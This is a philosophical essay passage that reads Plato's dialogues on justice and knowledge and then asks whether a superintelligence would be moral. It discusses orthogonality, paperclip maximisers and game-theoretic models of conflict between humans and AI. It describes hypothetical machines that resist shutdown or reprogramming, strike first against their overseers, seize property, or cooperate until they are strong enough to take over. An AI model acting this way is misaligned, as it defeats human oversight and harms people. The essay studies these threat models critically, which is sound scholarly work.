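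The examples don't prove as much as Socrates needs. A musician can't make a pupil unmusical by playing well for him, but he could deliberately teach him badly, and his knowledge of music would help him do it. Heat, unlike the musician, can't choose its effects. Socrates needs a reason to think that a just man is more like heat than like a music teacher, and if he had one, he could have used it in his argument with Gorgias.

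"Harm" also has a narrow meaning here. Paul Shorey notes in his translation of the dialogue that if justice is the whole of human excellence, the only real harm one can do to a man is to make him less just, wise or good. A thief who takes an honest man's gold may leave him as honest as before. In that case the thief hasn't harmed him in this sense, so a rule against harming anyone wouldn't forbid the theft. Polemarchus doesn't understand the rule that way when he agrees to it, and he would want it to protect people's property and lives as well as their characters.

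### The ruling art

In the *Euthydemus* (291b–292e), Socrates runs into the same problem when he looks for the knowledge that makes people happy. He tells Crito that he and Cleinias thought they had found it in the art of ruling, because generals and other experts hand over their results to the ruler, who knows how to use them. Medicine produces health and farming produces food, so they then asked what ruling produces.

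The ruler's art must produce something good. But Socrates and Cleinias have already agreed that nothing is good except some kind of knowledge, so it isn't enough for a ruler to make the citizens rich, free and united, since those things are in themselves neither good nor bad. He has to make them wise. Socrates asks what they will be wise about. It can't be shoemaking or carpentry, because shoes and tables are neither good nor bad either, so the ruler can teach them only his own art. They will use it to make other people good, and those people will make others good in turn. Socrates admits that he can't say in what respect any of these people will be good, and that he and Cleinias were like children chasing larks.

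Here the knowledge Socrates wants is clearly directed at others, since it is meant to make the citizens good. But he can't say what good it does them, because he claims that only wisdom is good in itself. That claim was also his best reply to the man with a ring of invisibility, since it means that a stolen field is worth nothing to the thief. But then the victim has lost nothing of value either, which makes it hard to explain why taking the field was unjust.

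The *Gorgias* has a fuller account of what a ruler should produce. On Shaw's reading, the true political craft puts people's souls in order by removing conflicts among their beliefs, fears and desires, until they can defend what remains under questioning. Shaw adds that Socrates thinks anyone with such a soul will hold that doing injustice is worse than suffering it, because everybody already has other attitudes that commit them to this. Making citizens good would then include making them unwilling to wrong each other, which gives the ruling art a recognisable purpose. This account depends on whether Callicles, for one, has the attitudes Socrates attributes to him.

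Shaw also denies that Socrates has this craft. Socrates tells Callicles that he is one of the few Athenians to attempt it, and compares himself to a doctor whom a pastry cook prosecutes before a jury of children. He expects the Athenians to convict him unjustly. A doctor can be an expert even if his patients resent him, but an expert in politics would have made his fellow citizens just, so they would not convict him unjustly. Shaw thinks Socrates has a coherent set of true beliefs, which he owes to the gods, and that this counts as virtue although it falls short of expertise. If so, Plato's best example of a just man lacks the knowledge that is supposed to make people just.

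### Clitophon's complaint

The *Clitophon*, a short dialogue that some scholars think Plato didn't write, is largely a complaint about this gap. Clitophon, who briefly defends Thrasymachus in the *Republic*, admires the speeches in which Socrates tells people to stop chasing money and care about justice. The speeches have convinced him, and he wants to know what to do next.

Clitophon asks Socrates' companions what justice produces. Medicine produces health as well as new doctors, and building produces houses as well as new builders. Justice may produce more just people, but he wants to know what else it produces. They suggest the beneficial and the advantageous, but any craft could claim to produce these, and Thrasymachus refuses to accept them as definitions of justice in the *Republic*. One companion proposes friendship within cities and explains it as agreement based on knowledge, but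 he can't say what the knowledge is about.

Clitophon then asked Socrates. As Moore (2012) describes it, justice first seemed to mean benefiting friends and harming enemies, but soon came to mean never harming anyone. Clitophon gave up, and now concludes (410b–c) that Socrates either doesn't know what justice is or doesn't want to tell him, and he is thinking of going to Thrasymachus instead. The dialogue ends before Socrates can answer.

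The complaint seems fair. "Never harm anyone" is about other people, but Clitophon can't follow it until someone tells him what counts as harm, and, as we have seen, Socrates' own account of harm would forbid little. Clitophon is also the opposite of the man who knows what justice is and doesn't care. Socrates' speeches have made him want to be just before he has any idea what justice is, so in his case, at least, the wish to be just didn't come from the knowledge.

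### The doctor's fee

If Socrates could fill in the details, and knowledge of justice turned out to be knowledge of how to do other people good, we would know what the knowledge is about but not why anyone would use it. Socrates himself makes this clear when he explains why doctors charge fees (*Republic* 346a–347a).

Socrates tells Thrasymachus that each craft provides its own benefit. Medicine provides health, and navigation provides safety at sea. If a sea voyage happens to cure the ship's pilot of an illness, that doesn't turn navigation into medicine. In the same way, a doctor who receives a fee gets it by practising a second craft, wage-earning, alongside medicine. A doctor who works for nothing still benefits his patient, but Thrasymachus agrees that the doctor himself gets no benefit from his craft without pay. Socrates concludes that this is why nobody takes on the trouble of ruling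 without some kind of wage.

A doctor's knowledge is therefore entirely about the patient, even if he is thinking only about his fee. If another patient offers him more, his knowledge of the first patient's illness gives him no reason to stay. He could also accept a bribe to let the patient die and use what he knows about the illness to make the death look natural. He would still be just as much an expert on health. Socrates has shown that medicine doesn't serve doctors, but he still needs to explain to Thrasymachus why doctors should serve anyone but themselves.

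The craft of wage-earning raises another problem for Socrates, because it seems to benefit the person who practises it. He could reply that the wage-earner is the object of this craft, as the body is the object of medicine. But then the principle that every craft serves its object would allow a craft of complete selfishness, and Thrasymachus could claim that his tyrant has mastered it.

One could connect knowing what justice is with being just by making the motive part of the definition of the political craft. Aristotle says that most politicians don't deserve the name of statesman, because a real statesman chooses noble deeds for their own sake, while most politicians go into politics for gain. Shaw similarly makes aiming at the good of people's souls the first requirement for political expertise, before any knowledge of souls. On this definition no expert in politics is ever corrupt. But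 a corrupt man could still know everything an expert knows, and he would be just as dangerous to the citizens even if we didn't call him an expert.

### What each route costs

The argument in the *Gorgias* has an advantage over Santas's derivation because it doesn't need the premise that justice benefits the just person. It therefore wouldn't fail if Archelaus turned out to be perfectly happy. It could also satisfy Prichard, since the man with the gold would return it because he understands what he owes, without first being told that doing so benefits his soul.

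But Socrates then has to hold that knowledge of justice motivates people by itself. Santas says that Plato never argues for this, and the passage with Gorgias supports him, since Gorgias simply agrees that a just man does what is just. By contrast, Plato argues repeatedly for the benefit premise. Those arguments have serious faults, but a doubter like Polus can at least learn from them what he is supposed to have missed.

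The claim is also stronger than moral internalism, a view many philosophers now defend, which holds that judging an act to be right necessarily brings *some* motivation to do it. Internalism allows for a man who is moved by the owner's claim to the gold but keeps it to ransom his brother. Such a man is a problem for Socrates, who told Gorgias that a just man will *never* wish to act unjustly. Socrates would have to show that the motive to be just always outweighs other motives. His argument in the *Protagoras* that knowledge can't be overcome by pleasure doesn't show this, because it compares only a person's own pleasures and pains.

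Such a motive is hard to reconcile with what Socrates tells Polus a few pages later, that people who kill or confiscate do so because they think it better for themselves. If all action is like that, knowing that they owe the gold to its owner has no effect on someone until they also think that returning it is good for them. Knowledge of justice can motivate people directly only if Morrison or Ahbel-Rappe is right that Socrates isn't a psychological egoist, and even then Socrates has to explain why concern for justice never loses to some other concern.

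The comparison with crafts makes it difficult for Socrates to insist that an embezzler who seems to know what justice is doesn't really know it. According to Tankha, Plato expects an expert to know a particular subject, produce its product regularly, and explain and teach it. An embezzler might pass all these tests. He could define justice, answer Socrates' questions about it, teach it to his children, and return deposits every time the owner was watching.

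## Whether the Socratic premises hold of a superintelligence

A machine might pass the embezzler's tests too. A superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than humans in nearly every intellectual field, would presumably explain justice better than Socrates did. Whether it would return the gold when nobody was watching depends on its goals, which its intelligence may not determine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this doubt its usual form in 2012. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips, including us, even though it isn't hostile to us.

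Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, in a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, an online post about the thesis. Socrates talks about wisdom, the knowledge of how to use such skills. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) similarly distinguishes the efficient pursuit of a given goal, which it calls intelligence, from wisdom, which involves questioning whether the goal is worth pursuing. Socrates could therefore accept the orthogonality thesis and say that the paperclip maker is clever but ignorant of the good. This reply is harder to defend if the machine surpasses us in every field, including ethics.

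The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so someone could accept it and still expect superintelligent machines to turn out well in practice. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version and begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee it any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good.

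### The hope that intelligence improves goals

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replaces the orthogonality thesis with a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", because he thinks separating intelligence from good goals usually takes some effort. He admits that a superintelligent paperclip maker could exist, since some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, he argues, education would only make people better at getting what they already wanted. He thinks it has also improved what they want, and credits it with helping to end slavery and emancipate women. He adds that most first-rate scientists despised Hitler, with Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan among the few exceptions.

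This is close to Socrates' own view, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Many of the scientists Aaronson lists on the Allied side were Jewish, so they had their own strong reasons to oppose Hitler. Their choice shows that clever people can recognise a threat to themselves, which is prudence. The history of slavery is better evidence, because many abolitionists had nothing to gain. But the people they persuaded could already feel pity, and we can't assume that a machine can.

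Many people share Aaronson's expectation. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, reports nine pre-registered studies with 3,895 participants. In one, 695 people in the UK read about a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI, which experts had supposedly rated very high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Those who read that the agent was highly intelligent expected it to be more moral, a medium-sized effect (partial eta squared 0.11).

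"Moral" might have meant only that the agent understood morality. In a later study with 362 people, Myers and Everett therefore defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, and asked separately about moral competence (such as knowing and explaining moral norms) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them). Participants rated an agent of low intelligence before and after a breakthrough made it superintelligent. They thought the breakthrough improved both its moral competence and its moral motivation. The effect on motivation was larger when the agent was an AI (Cohen's *d* = 1.07) than when it was a human (0.56), although we have more reason to expect intelligence and moral motivation to be linked in humans, who depend on cooperation.

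In the last study, 365 people said directly how the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Their trust depended mainly on the motivation they supposed it had, which was not mentioned in the description of its intelligence.

The experiments measure what people believe, and the belief could still be true. Myers and Everett accept that more capable models now tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that capable models without it don't show the same alignment. If they are right, training does for these models what Brown thought a good upbringing did for Plato's guardians.

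### Knowing what is right and making paperclips

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that arguments from moral understanding rest on a misreading of the orthogonality thesis. The thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and allows that a superintelligence might reason about morality better than anyone.

1. A superintelligence does only what serves the goals it already has.
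2. Its only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.
3. Replacing this goal with a morally better one would, in nearly all situations, lead to fewer paperclips.
4. So it has no reason, by its present goal, to make the change, even if it knows which goal is morally better.

In a short summary of the article, Dung compares this to playing for a football team. A player who wants their team to win has a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because they might then join it.

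The first step resembles Socrates' claim that people act only for what they take to be good for them. But Socrates can hope to reform a thief by showing him that theft makes him miserable, because the thief already wants to be happy. Telling the paperclip maker that theft is wrong, or even bad for it, would have no effect unless theft reduced the number of paperclips.

Dung offers two replies to the objection that people do change their final goals. The first is that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up. This seems wrong, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. The second is that machines may differ from us because of how engineers make them. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify, and they can choose almost any reward. Some systems have learned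 to collect points in a video game with great skill by going round in circles forever, never finishing the game. Dung admits that this leaves open whether designers could produce much broader abilities whatever reward they chose.

### Reconsidering a goal

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that people who fear a superintelligence use "intelligence" in two ways. *Instrumental* intelligence finds means to a given goal, and Müller and Cannon accept that it can serve any goal. But they argue that to escape human control, a machine would need *general* intelligence, which includes stepping back from a task and asking what matters. For example, an adult playing chess with a child may decide to lose, because the point is for both to enjoy the game. They see no reason why a generally intelligent machine couldn't reconsider its goals in this way.

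Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary program, AlphaGo+++, which is superintelligent and wants to win at the board game go. According to those who fear such machines, it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it would apparently never conclude that some things are more important than winning at go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

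In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the program could consider whether something is more important than winning at go. It could also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to reject the idea. If "important" means important for winning at go, then nothing is more important than winning. A paperclip-making AI that considers preserving ecosystems instead will likewise compare the two goals by how many paperclips each leads to, and will usually keep the one it has.

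Häggström describes an exception in which a paperclip maker changes its own goal. A stronger machine threatens to smash the paperclip maker and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, it will get 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, which will be kept safe permanently. It rewrites its goal at once because doing so secures more paperclips than refusing would.

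Häggström's reply works only if the machine has to judge every goal by the one it already has. A person can wonder whether he cares too much about money without judging the answer by how rich it would make him. Häggström suspects that people can do this because they are confused about what they want. He also concedes that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

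### What the machine would have to learn

Häggström lists what would have to be true for intelligence to make a superintelligent machine moral. There must be objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them (he calls this moral cognitivism), and knowing them must make such an agent act on them (a strong moral internalism). He calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they all hold, though he doesn't rule it out. Socrates needs much the same assumptions when he tells Gorgias that anyone who has learned what is just is himself just.

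In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of the philosophers who specialise in these questions accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41 per cent towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards its rival, externalism. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fewer people probably accept both realism and internalism than the separate figures suggest.

Internalism is usually weaker than Häggström's package requires, because it guarantees only *some* motivation, which a stronger desire for paperclips could outweigh. Many internalists also make an exception for agents who are psychologically abnormal or not practically rational, and a machine might be either. Bostrom's thesis could be true even if moral truths motivated everyone who fully understood them, because a machine might be perfect at choosing means without being fully rational in other ways.

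Dung grants the strong version of internalism, which allows no exceptions, and still thinks it gives us no protection, because it is only a criterion for calling something a moral judgment. Suppose a machine writes excellent papers on ethics, says that killing is wrong, and then kills everyone to make paperclips. A strong internalist will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, and Socrates could likewise say that it never really knew this. As with the man who drinks another jug of wine, this reply saves the theory by setting a higher standard for knowledge, but it does nothing to prevent the killing.

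In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) also makes motivation part of the definition, proposing that a machine has an ethics of its own only if it works out moral principles for itself, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds inconsistencies. The murderous ethicist would fail the second condition. This is a sensible way to decide whose ethics a machine is following, but it gives us no reason to expect that a machine good at moral reasoning will also intend to act on its conclusions.

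Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, she thinks there is a "decent chance" that humans and machines will come to agree about them. But she insists that a free agent can recognise an obligation and still not fulfil it, which Socrates would have to deny.

She also asks why a machine that had acquired human-friendly values wouldn't delete them. We would refuse a "Psychopathy Pill" that stopped us caring about babies, even if someone offered us a reward for taking it, because we care about babies now. She thinks a machine that wholeheartedly shared our values would likewise refuse to delete them. This is plausible, because agents tend to protect the values they have. But the paperclip maker refuses to become an ecologist for the same reason, so whether this tendency is good news depends on which values the machine starts with.

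### Two senses of a machine's own good

Prudential intellectualism is about what is best for the agent, so to apply it to a machine we need to decide what "best for the machine" means.

"Good" might mean whatever best fulfils the machine's goals. The thesis then implies that a paperclip maker that knows how to make the most paperclips will do so. Häggström thinks this is true by definition, because an AI's goals are what it acts to achieve. Socrates had to argue at length against *akrasia* (weakness of will), but this definition rules it out for a machine. The claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it holds whether the goal is to make paperclips or to cure malaria. For the benefit premise to hold, acting justly would always have to produce the most paperclips, and Bostrom's story gives us good reason to doubt that.

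The machine's good might instead be objective, as Socrates thinks a healthy soul is good for a person whether or not he values it. If every machine that knew its own good pursued it, a superintelligence with this knowledge couldn't have paperclips as its only final goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be false. But this would show only that the machine pursues its own good. To conclude that it would spare people, we would still need the benefit premise, that harming them is bad for the machine.

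This second version also needs a reason to think that the machine wants what is objectively good for it at all. When Socrates asked Cleinias whether all human beings wish to do well, the answer seemed so obvious that the question was silly. We can't assume the same answer for a machine, whose designers may have rewarded it only for making paperclips.

### Whether anything is good for a machine

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that present AI systems have a good of their own. A living thing must keep rebuilding itself from food and other resources or die, so some things are good for it and others bad. Natural selection shaped animals' perception and reasoning to serve their survival, so their intelligence and values developed together. An AI system produces answers for people, and if its power fails, it relies on the data centre's staff to restore it. Heylighen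 concludes that such systems have acquired preferences from us but that nothing can go well or badly for them.

If he is right, Santas's derivation doesn't apply to such a machine, since justice can't benefit something that has no good. The machine would also have no selfish reason to wrong us. Heylighen thinks the desire to dominate comes from competing for resources over many generations, which AI systems haven't done. The link he finds between intelligence and survival also gives little support to moral intellectualism. A hawk's eyesight and its values evolved together, but that doesn't make the hawk less dangerous to mice.

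Heylighen nevertheless thinks that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model will almost certainly complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" or something similar. But this shows only what Myers and Everett call moral competence. Heylighen himself wants guardrails in case users give a model bad goals, which suggests that a model can have moral knowledge and still behave badly.

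His more general argument is that intelligence can't work without values. With about 30 possible moves a turn, a 60-turn chess game could go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, too many for anyone to examine, so a player needs values to pick out what is relevant. Dung says a critic needs this kind of argument, one that makes certain goals a precondition of solving problems. But the values needn't be moral. As Lu recalls, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using massive computation and its designers' rules for evaluating positions. A paperclip maker could likewise judge everything by how useful it is for making paperclips.

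Sekatskaya expects advanced future systems to be agents that value their own autonomy and freedom from coercion. If they do, we could wrong them. But self-protection alone wouldn't show that a machine has a good of its own. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would resist being turned off simply because it can't make them when it is off.

A machine that felt pleasure and pain would have a good of its own, since things could go well or badly for it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) reports the philosopher David Pearce's claim that pain and pleasure reveal what is really valuable, which implies that an advanced AI could discover moral truth by examining its own pain and pleasure. It might well learn that its own pain is bad for it. But to conclude that it should spare us pain, it would also have to learn that pain matters whoever feels it, and care about that.

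Socrates could answer that injustice damages the soul, but the paperclip maker seems to have nothing that injustice could damage. If the damage is disorder, a machine with a single goal is safe from it, and is even better organised than Taylor's Don Juan. If the damage is false belief about what benefits the wrongdoer, a machine that counts its paperclips accurately will learn exactly how many it gains from each theft. Judged by its own goal, the machine would be injured by anything that made it care less about paperclips, and becoming just would do that.

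Giving the machine a more human-like character wouldn't necessarily help. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Aristotle's account of character to language models, warns that whatever makes virtue possible in a machine makes vice possible too. A lasting disposition could favour domination or deception as easily as virtue. The paper therefore cautions against letting a machine's own regulatory interests define what is good.

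### The ore under the field

Suppose a system that a company built to make paperclips becomes a superintelligence. The best iron ore lies under a farmer's field, and no one could stop the machine from seizing it. The machine knows that seizing the field would be unjust. If its good consists only in fulfilling its goals, it will take the field whenever that means more paperclips.

Suppose instead that it has an objective good and knows what that is. What it does then depends on three premises:

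- **Prudence:** it always does what it knows to be best for itself.
- **Benefit:** acting justly is always best for it.
- **Direct motive:** knowing that an act is just is enough to make it act justly, whatever this does for its own good.

If neither its own good nor justice moves it, it goes on making paperclips.

| Prudence | Benefit | Direct motive | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Leaves the field alone, for either reason. |
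| Yes | Yes | No | Leaves the field alone, because taking it would be bad for itself. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Impossible if taking the field is best for it: it would have to take it and leave it. |
| Yes | No | No | Takes the field if that is best for itself. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Leaves the field alone because that is just, and is better off as a result. |
| No | Yes | No | Takes the field for the ore, though it knows this is bad for itself. |
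| No | No | Yes | Leaves the field alone, even if it is worse off as a result. |
| No | No | No | Takes the field for the ore, whether or not this is good for itself. |

The third row shows that Socrates needs the benefit premise even if knowledge of justice motivates people directly. Without that premise, an agent could face a choice in which one thesis implies that it will act justly and the other implies that it won't.

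In the sixth and eighth rows, the machine is neither self-interested nor benevolent, so we can't appeal to its self-interest or its conscience. It sacrifices its own good as readily as the farmer's, and would melt itself down if that were the only way to get a few more paperclips. If Heylighen is right that machines have no good of their own, the first two premises don't apply, and only a direct motive to be just could protect the field.

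The machines that leave the field alone needn't be benevolent either. One might respect the farmer's property, buy its ore elsewhere, and do nothing when his house catches fire. A benevolent machine might take his field to feed a hungry town.

A machine that always did what was objectively right could be even worse for us. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example in which the true morality is simply to maximise pleasure. The machine would rearrange matter into whatever form feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the machine would have strong moral reasons to kill us. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which it leaves us the Milky Way and converts the rest of the accessible universe.

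Häggström adds that reflection might lead machines to a limited range of final goals, narrower than the orthogonality thesis allows (almost any goal) but wider than the Tall Order allows (only the goal that morality prescribes). For example, a machine might think hard about paperclips, decide they are pointless, and devote itself to proving theorems, for which it might want to build a data centre on the farmer's field.

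## Whether a self-interested superintelligence would treat others well

Suppose a superintelligence has a good of its own, knows what that good is and always pursues it, so that prudential intellectualism is true of it. This excludes a machine that would melt itself down to make a few more paperclips, because we can learn little about self-interest from such a machine. Plato's arguments for the benefit premise don't show that taking the farmer's field would be bad for the superintelligence, so anyone who expects it to behave well needs another reason.

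Most writers on this question take a machine's good to be whatever furthers its goals. Their arguments also apply to a machine with an objective good, as long as land, energy and computing power would help it live well. If its good were Socratic wisdom, it might have little use for such resources.

### Three routes to benevolence

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat people better. The agent might see that cooperation gets it what it wants, acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that each is either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent machine unless its designers deliberately bring it about.

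The first route is the most familiar from human life. According to LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a reference entry Fox helped edit, people often cooperate because they expect a favour in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misbehaviour. These motives work only if other people can find out what the agent did and make it better or worse off. *Benevolence* concludes that benevolence is useful to a machine only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is. A much more intelligent machine could ignore our rewards and punishments, like the man who moves a boundary stone when nobody can tell.

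Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, replied to a talk in which Fox made this argument. He agrees that we should build benevolence into machines rather than wait for it to appear, but he thinks Fox dismisses the second possibility too quickly. Fox had pointed to how people treat horses, which can't do much to reward or punish us. Cannon answers that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. It is, but its supporters mostly act out of sympathy, so the example supports the third route and not the first. The movement has also achieved less than one might hope. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that industrial-scale mistreatment of farm animals is still legal and common.

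Cannon also asks whether a superintelligence could win at chess or make money if it destroyed the conditions that make chess and money possible. Depending on those conditions gives a machine with such goals a reason to keep some people alive, but not to treat them well, since it could play chess against prisoners. A machine whose good was solitary contemplation wouldn't need an opponent.

More broadly, he doubts that a superintelligence could last if it failed to respond to the evolutionary pressures that have made humans more benevolent. But humans faced those pressures while living among people about as strong as themselves, and Fox thinks that condition will no longer hold. Several superintelligences of similar strength might well learn to be fair to one another, but that fairness could also help them rob everyone else more efficiently, as it does for the thieves in Socrates' example.

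The second route starts from the fact that someone who always calculates their own advantage is a risky partner. If other people could read an agent's motives, it might benefit from becoming the kind of agent that keeps its promises even when breaking them would be better for it, because they would trust it only then. A machine might do this more thoroughly than any human, by rewriting its own code and letting everyone inspect it. It would then sometimes keep a promise when it knew that doing so was bad for it, so prudential intellectualism would no longer be true of it, even though it made the change out of self-interest.

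This works only if people can check the code and have something to offer that is worth the sacrifice. A superintelligence might write code that no human could understand, or include a clause that cancels its good behaviour in ten years. If it can simply take the field, it doesn't need the farmer's trust.

The third route is for the machine to come to value treating others well as an end in itself. The LessWrong entry credits Kant with describing how this can happen to people who at first behave well for their own advantage. It considers such a change unlikely in a powerful machine, because an agent that replaces a goal usually becomes less likely to achieve it. Dung later made the same argument about a machine whose goal is to make paperclips. Cannon finds the argument weak, since people and even existing programs have competing goals that adjust to circumstances. He is right that people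 change in this way, but they seldom decide to. They tend to grow fond of others while busy with something else. A self-interested machine that supervised its own development could notice that it was becoming fond of the farmer and stop the change.

Mirror-touch synaesthetes feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, David Pearce imagines a superintelligence with a perfected form of this ability. It would feel our pain as its own, so it couldn't wantonly hurt us. In Pearce's view, people who don't feel the pain of others are missing an objective fact about the world, so the machine could prevent this change of heart only by remaining ignorant. This is very close to Socrates' view, because it makes cruelty a kind of ignorance. It would also make self-interest enough to protect the farmer, at least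 from pain, because his suffering would be bad for the machine.

G Gordon Worley III, a reader of Pearce's piece, objects that humans understand other minds with the same machinery they use to understand their own, and that a superintelligence might do it differently. A vet can work out exactly where a horse hurts without feeling the pain. Pearce would say that the vet's understanding is incomplete, but the machine needs only enough understanding to predict what the farmer will do. A machine that did feel everyone's pain could also end it by killing us painlessly. Pearce himself says such a machine would not be especially friendly to humans and might turn our matter into "a blissful smart angel".

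### Trade and legal rights

Salib and Goldstein try to make the first route work by changing the law. At present, companies own the AI systems they build. If a company discovers that a system's goals differ from its own, it will want to turn the system off or reprogram it, and a capable system will want to prevent this. Each side therefore has a reason to strike first. In the payoffs they give for this situation, shown below, the first number is the machine's and the second is ours.

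| | Humans attack | Humans leave the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machine attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Machine leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so they both attack and end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

People might try giving machines a right not to be turned off. In the version Salib and Goldstein consider, people may still make a machine work for them, but the law limits how badly they can treat it. An obedient machine gets 1,500 and people get 3,500. Since attacking would bring the machine only 1,000, it obeys. But this depends on the exact numbers. If an unanswered attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, people have only 3,999 to divide with an obedient machine. The machine will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people want to keep more than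 the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so no division satisfies both. People might also take the right away later, and a machine that expected this would attack now.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that machines should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. They have ordinary bargains in mind, such as people supplying computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides gain from each bargain, and the prospect of many more makes peace worth more to them than victory. A contract between humans and machines not to destroy each other would be useless, because nobody would be left to go to court after a breach.

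If trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, peace is worth 6,000 and a surprise attack only 5,000, so a machine that expects us to keep the peace will keep it too. But if it expects us to attack, it still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Trade therefore gives two self-interested parties a reason to keep the peace only if each is fairly confident that the other will. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are not a panacea.

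Their proposal doesn't require the two sides to be equally strong. They mention the small fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to clean their teeth. The predator could eat the cleaner, but it would rather have clean teeth. A similar arrangement with machines would depend on our having something comparable to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that we might, even if machines became better than us at every task, because a machine's time could be so valuable that the machine would still benefit from leaving some work to people.

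This is the economists' principle of comparative advantage. It shows that trading with us can be better for the machine than doing all the work itself, but not that trading is better than taking what we own. The machine might gain more by mining the farmer's field than by buying everything he could produce in his lifetime.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) examines the choice between trade and theft by imagining a machine that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. People will punish a theft if doing so would leave them better off than letting it go. The machine foresees this and buys the zinc if the punishment would be harsh enough. Thompson then removes people's defences from the scenario one at a time.

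- People can't punish the machine, but they can move to a place that a rival machine controls. The first machine limits what it takes so that they won't leave.
- They have nowhere to go. A patient machine still leaves them enough to keep producing, because it wants to take more from them next year.
- The machine has no lasting interest in their prosperity. They can threaten to produce only what they need to survive, so it has to pay in advance for anything more.

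Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted machine that we can't punish or escape. Prudential intellectualism would help prevent this, since an agent that measures near and distant goods correctly, as Socrates recommends in the *Protagoras*, isn't short-sighted. But a far-sighted machine might trade with us peacefully for thirty years until it was strong enough to do without us.

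A patient ruler of people who can't leave would also treat them much as Thrasymachus' shepherd treats his flock, taking as much as it could without reducing what it could take later. The people would survive, but they would not be treated justly. Thompson's machine spares people because it wants what they make. If it wants only the ore under a farmer's field, it has no reason to spare the farmer.

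### Gewirth's argument from agency

András Kornai, a mathematician and computer scientist, hopes for a guarantee that doesn't depend on our having anything to trade. In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), he borrows an argument that the philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. Each step is supposed to be one that any agent must accept.

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard that purpose as good.
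3. I can't act for any purpose without freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every other such agent has it too.

Gewirth concludes that every agent should respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as its own. A self-interested superintelligence could readily accept the first four steps. Kornai points out that they resemble a common reason to fear such machines, namely that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to protect itself and gather resources. If Gewirth's argument works, the same needs commit the machine to leaving us alone.

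Kornai wants to turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof that a computer can check. No machine, however clever, can square the circle with ruler and compass, and he wants ethics to constrain machines just as firmly. E. J. Bond, a critic of Gewirth, complained that the argument turns "wickedness into a kind of intellectual incompetence". Kornai replies that this is the whole point, a reply Socrates might also have given.

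The fifth step is the weak one. I may need my freedom without anyone else having a duty to respect it. A chess player can't win without her king, but she doesn't think her opponent is obliged to spare it. The machine could likewise intend to defend its own freedom, expect the farmer to defend his, and deny that either of them has a right to anything. It would have to admit that the farmer has as good a reason to resist as it has to attack, but it could consistently admit this and go on attacking. Gewirth has replies to people who deny that any rights exist, and Kornai reports that philosophers still disagree about whether the argument succeeds.

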